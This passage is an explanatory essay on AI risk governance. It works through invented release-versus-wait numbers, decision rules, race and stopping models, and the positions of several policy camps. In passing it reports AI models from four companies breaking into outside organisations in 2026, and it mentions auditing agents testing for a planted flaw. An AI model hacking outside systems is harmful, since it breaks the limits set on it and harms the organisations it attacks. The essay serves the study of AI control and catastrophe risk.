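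Developers can combine these options, which Yao calls "distinct development paths", because not every system needs a single treatment throughout. A developer has to decide what to build, what safeguards to add, and how much of the remaining risk to accept. The last decision is unavoidable because even a verified system may have the wrong specification.

Some options conflict. For example, a tight limit on training compute would rule out readable sparse models. Other options strengthen each other. If a ceiling keeps a general model's hacking ability low, the model is less likely to find a gap in the checked structure around it. The structure also limits the damage if the tests used to enforce the ceiling understated that ability.

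### Is there a fourth option?

Yao's follow-up paper claims there are no other options. Letting "accept risk" cover whatever the other options leave out makes any list exhaustive, but it hides at least three further proposals.

Researchers could **extend verification**. Yao excludes this option based on theorems that don't rule it out. Still, someone who expects proofs to cover large models in ten years needs another policy until then, so this option can only supplement the others.

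Governments could decide **never to build** some systems. This differs from limiting capability, because Yao's limit would allow any system that people can check, while a permanent ban would hold even if somebody proved the system safe. The bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders leaves some doubt about which of these they want. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, but Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". A superintelligent system that people had shown they could control would fit only the first description.

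People could also **strengthen human abilities**. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* ties the limit to human abilities, so better-equipped people would justify a higher limit. If an agent writes 2,000 lines of code an hour and a reviewer can check 200, the company can slow the agent down or give the reviewer better tools. A small proof checker is a better tool for this than another large model, which nobody has verified either.

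### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company has finished a powerful AI system. It can release the system now or spend a year making it safer. All the numbers here are invented:

- B = 100 is the benefit if the release goes well.
- L = 1,000 is the loss if it causes a catastrophe.
- p = 5% is the chance of a catastrophe if the company releases now.
- q = 3% is the chance if it waits.
- c = 10 is the cost of the delay.

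The expected values are

release now: (1 − p)B − pL = 95 − 50 = 45

wait: (1 − q)B − qL − c = 97 − 30 − 10 = 57

Subtracting one from the other, waiting is better when

(p − q)(B + L) > c

which here means 22 against 10. B and L appear together because a catastrophe brings the loss and also destroys the benefit.

Never releasing the system is worth 0 in this example. With B, L and c unchanged, other risks give other answers:

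| Risk now | Risk after waiting | Release now | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 45 | 57 | Wait |
| 5% | 4.5% | 45 | 40.5 | Release now |
| 1% | 0.5% | 89 | 84.5 | Release now |
| 10% | 3% | −10 | 57 | Wait |
| 10% | 9% | −10 | −9 | Never release |

Waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.91 percentage points, and nobody can measure that risk so precisely. Distinguishing a 5% risk from a 4% risk by counting catastrophes would require about 6,700 releases at each risk level.

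The choice also depends on whose losses count. If the company cares about only 300 of the 1,000, waiting gains it 8 and loses it 10, so it should release now. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors should accept larger gambles. If instead L exceeds 2,900, perhaps because it includes losses to future generations, even the 3% risk is too high and the company should never release.

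So far, the company has always released the system after the wait. A pause can be worth more if the company might learn something that makes it stop. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system carries a 1% risk and a 20% chance that it carries a 21% risk, which again averages 5%. A year of testing reveals which risk the system carries but doesn't reduce it. The company then releases the system if the risk is 1%, which is worth 89, or abandons it if the risk is 21%, which is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 89 − 10 = 61.2, compared with 45 for releasing now.

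If the company would release the system whatever the tests found, waiting is worth only 35. If the tests are imperfect but raise no false alarms, they have to catch the dangerous system at least 38% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile. Anthropic's auditing agents reached that rate on a planted flaw only when they pooled their findings. A ceiling that developers can lift on evidence therefore needs good tests and someone who will keep it in place when the results are bad.

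### If a rival will not wait

Now suppose that with probability r, a rival releases an equally risky system during the year. If the rival's release takes the place of the company's, the company has paid for the delay and the world faces the 5% risk anyway. Waiting then pays only if

(1 − r)(p − q)(B + L) > c

which holds when r is below about 0.55. If the rival is careless and its system carries a 10% risk, r has to be below about 0.16. This is the case that developers usually have in mind when they say that a careful company must stay ahead.

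But this result depends on assuming that only one of the two systems can cause the catastrophe. Suppose instead that both companies will release their systems regardless, and each system adds its own independent risk. The total risk is then 9.75% if the company releases now and 7.85% if it waits. The difference is worth 20.9, so waiting is better even if the rival is certain to go ahead. The single-system assumption is reasonable if the first superintelligence determines everything that follows. It fits the incidents of 2026 poorly, because four companies' models broke into outside organisations, and restraint by any one company would not have prevented the others' failures.

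The probability r may also depend on what the company does. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation). If that is right, a law that makes American companies wait also gives them more time before a rival catches up.

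### When people disagree about the probabilities

The 5% and 3% in the example might come from combining two camps. The optimists put the risk at 1%, now or later. The pessimists put it at 17% now and 9% after a year. Someone who gives the optimists three times as much weight gets averages of 5% and 3%. The outcomes are:

| | If the optimists are right | If the pessimists are right |
|---|---|---|
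| Release now | 89 | −87 |
| Wait | 79 | −9 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

**Expected value** multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. With the three-to-one weights, releasing now is worth 45 and waiting 57, as before. Waiting is the best choice whenever the pessimists' weight is between about 11% and 90%, so people who disagree widely about the weights can still agree to wait.

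The usual objection is that nobody can justify any particular weights, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for the same reason. Another objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses can dominate the result, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion counts as much as a certain loss of 1,000.

**Minimax regret**, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no weights. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Releasing now has a regret of 87 if the pessimists are right. Never releasing has a regret of 89 if the optimists are right. Waiting has a regret of 10 or 9, depending on who is right, so under this rule the company should wait.

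The standard objection is that adding an option nobody would take can change the answer. Suppose the company could also release the system with no safeguards at all, which would be worth 180 if the optimists are right and −1,000 if the pessimists are. The company would reject that option because its possible regret is 1,000. But having it available raises the largest regret from waiting to 101 and the largest regret from releasing now to 91, so the company should now release at once instead of waiting.

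Strict **precaution** means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst cases here are −87, −9 and 0, and the 0 comes from never releasing the system, so the rule favors that option. Under the weaker form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. By that standard, the optimists can't demand an immediate release just because the pessimists haven't proved their case, but it doesn't settle whether the company should wait or never release the system.

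In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution forbids everything, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. In the example, never releasing looks safe only because the table gives it a value of 0. If a rival is certain to release the same system in the company's place, never releasing also has a worst case of −87, so precaution gives no reason to prefer it to releasing now.

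### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A worst-case rule is easier to use if someone can narrow the range of cases. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies such a rule to a combination of a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month to about 1%. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't take the lead. A regulator wants to promise both without knowing how productive safety research is.

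Gan's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Without protection, the final model's monthly hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

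If a lab put all its computing power into safety, the research would take 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. At half the assumed productivity, the research would take 34.4 months, so no policy could keep both promises. Finishing in time requires at least 0.57 of the assumed productivity, and nobody knows whether the real figure is that high.

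One policy comes close to working at this minimum. The lab first puts everything into safety research, then develops the technology along the path it would otherwise have taken. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late can repeat the original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The version Gan studies in most detail requires productivity at most 21% above the minimum. At that productivity, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13% of the value over the full five years.

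Even an 8% chance of catastrophe is very high, and a monthly limit on risk can allow much more than that because the risk accumulates. The AI Futures Project suggested a limit of 1% a month for each company. A company at that limit for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. With three such companies, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 60% if their risks were independent.

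Outside assessors would also have to estimate the monthly hazard, which nobody can verify. A regulator could instead fix how companies divide their computing power. One of the AI Futures Project's examples reserves at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Inspectors could check these shares more easily, though they would have to decide what counts as safety research. In Gan's analysis, if safety research turns out to be less productive than expected, a ceiling on risk leads to longer delays, whereas fixed shares of computing power lead to more danger.

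### Why racing teams cut corners

The example treated the rival's behaviour as a fixed probability, but the rival is making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

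A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams all choose the same safety level without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e · s to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team gains e when it does. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

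e · s/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e · n)

up to a maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1, the full range of skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) then choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The formulas for better-informed teams give these chances of disaster:

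| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case, and so does having fewer teams at this value of μ. More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it drops precautions. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader always wins, but it cuts its own safety when the second team is close behind.

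In the model, teams choose once and can't react to one another over time, only the winner can cause a disaster, and everyone knows how safety affects risk. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts for real companies, but it does explain how teams that all dislike disaster can still end up with a high chance of one.

### What a shared standard changes

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium. For two enemies with μ = 1, each team's expected payoff there is 0.25, since each wins half the time and its AI works half the time. If both had to choose full safety, each would still win half the time but its AI would always work, doubling the payoff to 0.5.

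Each team would still be tempted to cheat, because secretly lowering its safety to 0.82 would let it win two races in three and raise its payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. A penalty of 0.05 would remove the temptation if cheating were always caught. If inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large.

An enforced standard also limits the danger created when teams know about each other's progress. If every team must keep its safety at 0.9 or higher, the chance of disaster can't exceed 10%, whatever the teams know. Companies that share information about their progress before anyone can enforce a standard may therefore speed up the race, while inspectors can safely check compliance with a standard already in place. In practice, though, nobody can directly measure a company's level of safety. A regulator can require particular tests or a waiting period, but a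 company can comply while neglecting safety elsewhere.

Amodei disputes that safety always puts a company at a disadvantage. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good recruits and other companies copy those practices to compete. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. In the race model, if such advantages offset half the disadvantage of safety, this would have the same effect as doubling μ. Two enemies would then choose full safety, but five would still have a 60% chance of disaster.

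Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company could set an example while in second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying the effect is weaker but still present when a company isn't in the lead.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model of when companies stop development. Two firms advance their technology, and each advance by the leader risks a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. While the risk is low, each firm prefers to continue regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too. This matches statements in January 2026 by the heads of Google DeepMind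 and Anthropic, who both favoured a pause if every competitor joined.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm has too little trust that the other is rational, however good the inspections are. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

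Armstrong and colleagues found that transparency can be dangerous, because a team that knows how close its rival is has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh mostly found that transparency helps, because a team that knows its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. These results are compatible because they concern different information. Inspectors who work under a shared limit should therefore report whether each company has kept to the limit, and reveal as little as possible about how capable its models are.

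In this model, even perfect transparency would not make the firms stop where society would want them to, because each firm counts only its own lost profits, not other people's lives. A firm keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the chance of disaster. If another month of progress would raise its profits by 2%, it will accept a 2% chance of disaster that month. So even firms that coordinate perfectly could still need a legal limit.

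### Where the main camps disagree

Much of the disagreement between the camps is about the numbers in the release example. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In the example, he expects q to fall close to zero if developers take enough care. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If p is 10% and a slower pace brings q down to 0.1%, waiting is worth 88.9 and is clearly the best choice. If q falls only to 9%, the company should never release the system.

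Those who favour quick deployment tend to think that p is already small, that delay is very costly, or that a rival will go ahead anyway. Bostrom's timing paper makes delay costly by counting the deaths of people now alive. Each camp's preferred mixture depends on a premise that the others reject or doubt:

| Camp | Preferred mixture | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Casar and Sanders | A permanent ban on superintelligence | No safeguard would make it acceptable |
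| MIRI's treaty team | A ceiling on training compute, with chip tracking | Rival states will sign, and inspectors can find nearly all the chips |
| AI Futures Project | A pause or slower pace in the US first, then international limits | Slowing American companies also slows their rivals |
| OpenAI | Shared limits that developers may pass once monitoring improves | Evidence about monitoring stays reliable as models improve |
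| Amodei | Legal thresholds, waiting periods and outside evaluators, while development continues | Careful developers can make the risk very small before rivals catch up |
| Supporters of guaranteed safe AI | Powerful AI that acts only within proven limits | People can write adequate specifications and world models |
| Drexler | Many bounded services, or general models in separate roles, with people deciding | Divided systems are useful enough to compete |
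| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual deployment with stronger defences | Society can recover from the harm and has time to prepare |
| Bostrom's timing paper | Fast development, then a short pause before full deployment | Only people now alive count, and success would greatly extend their lives |
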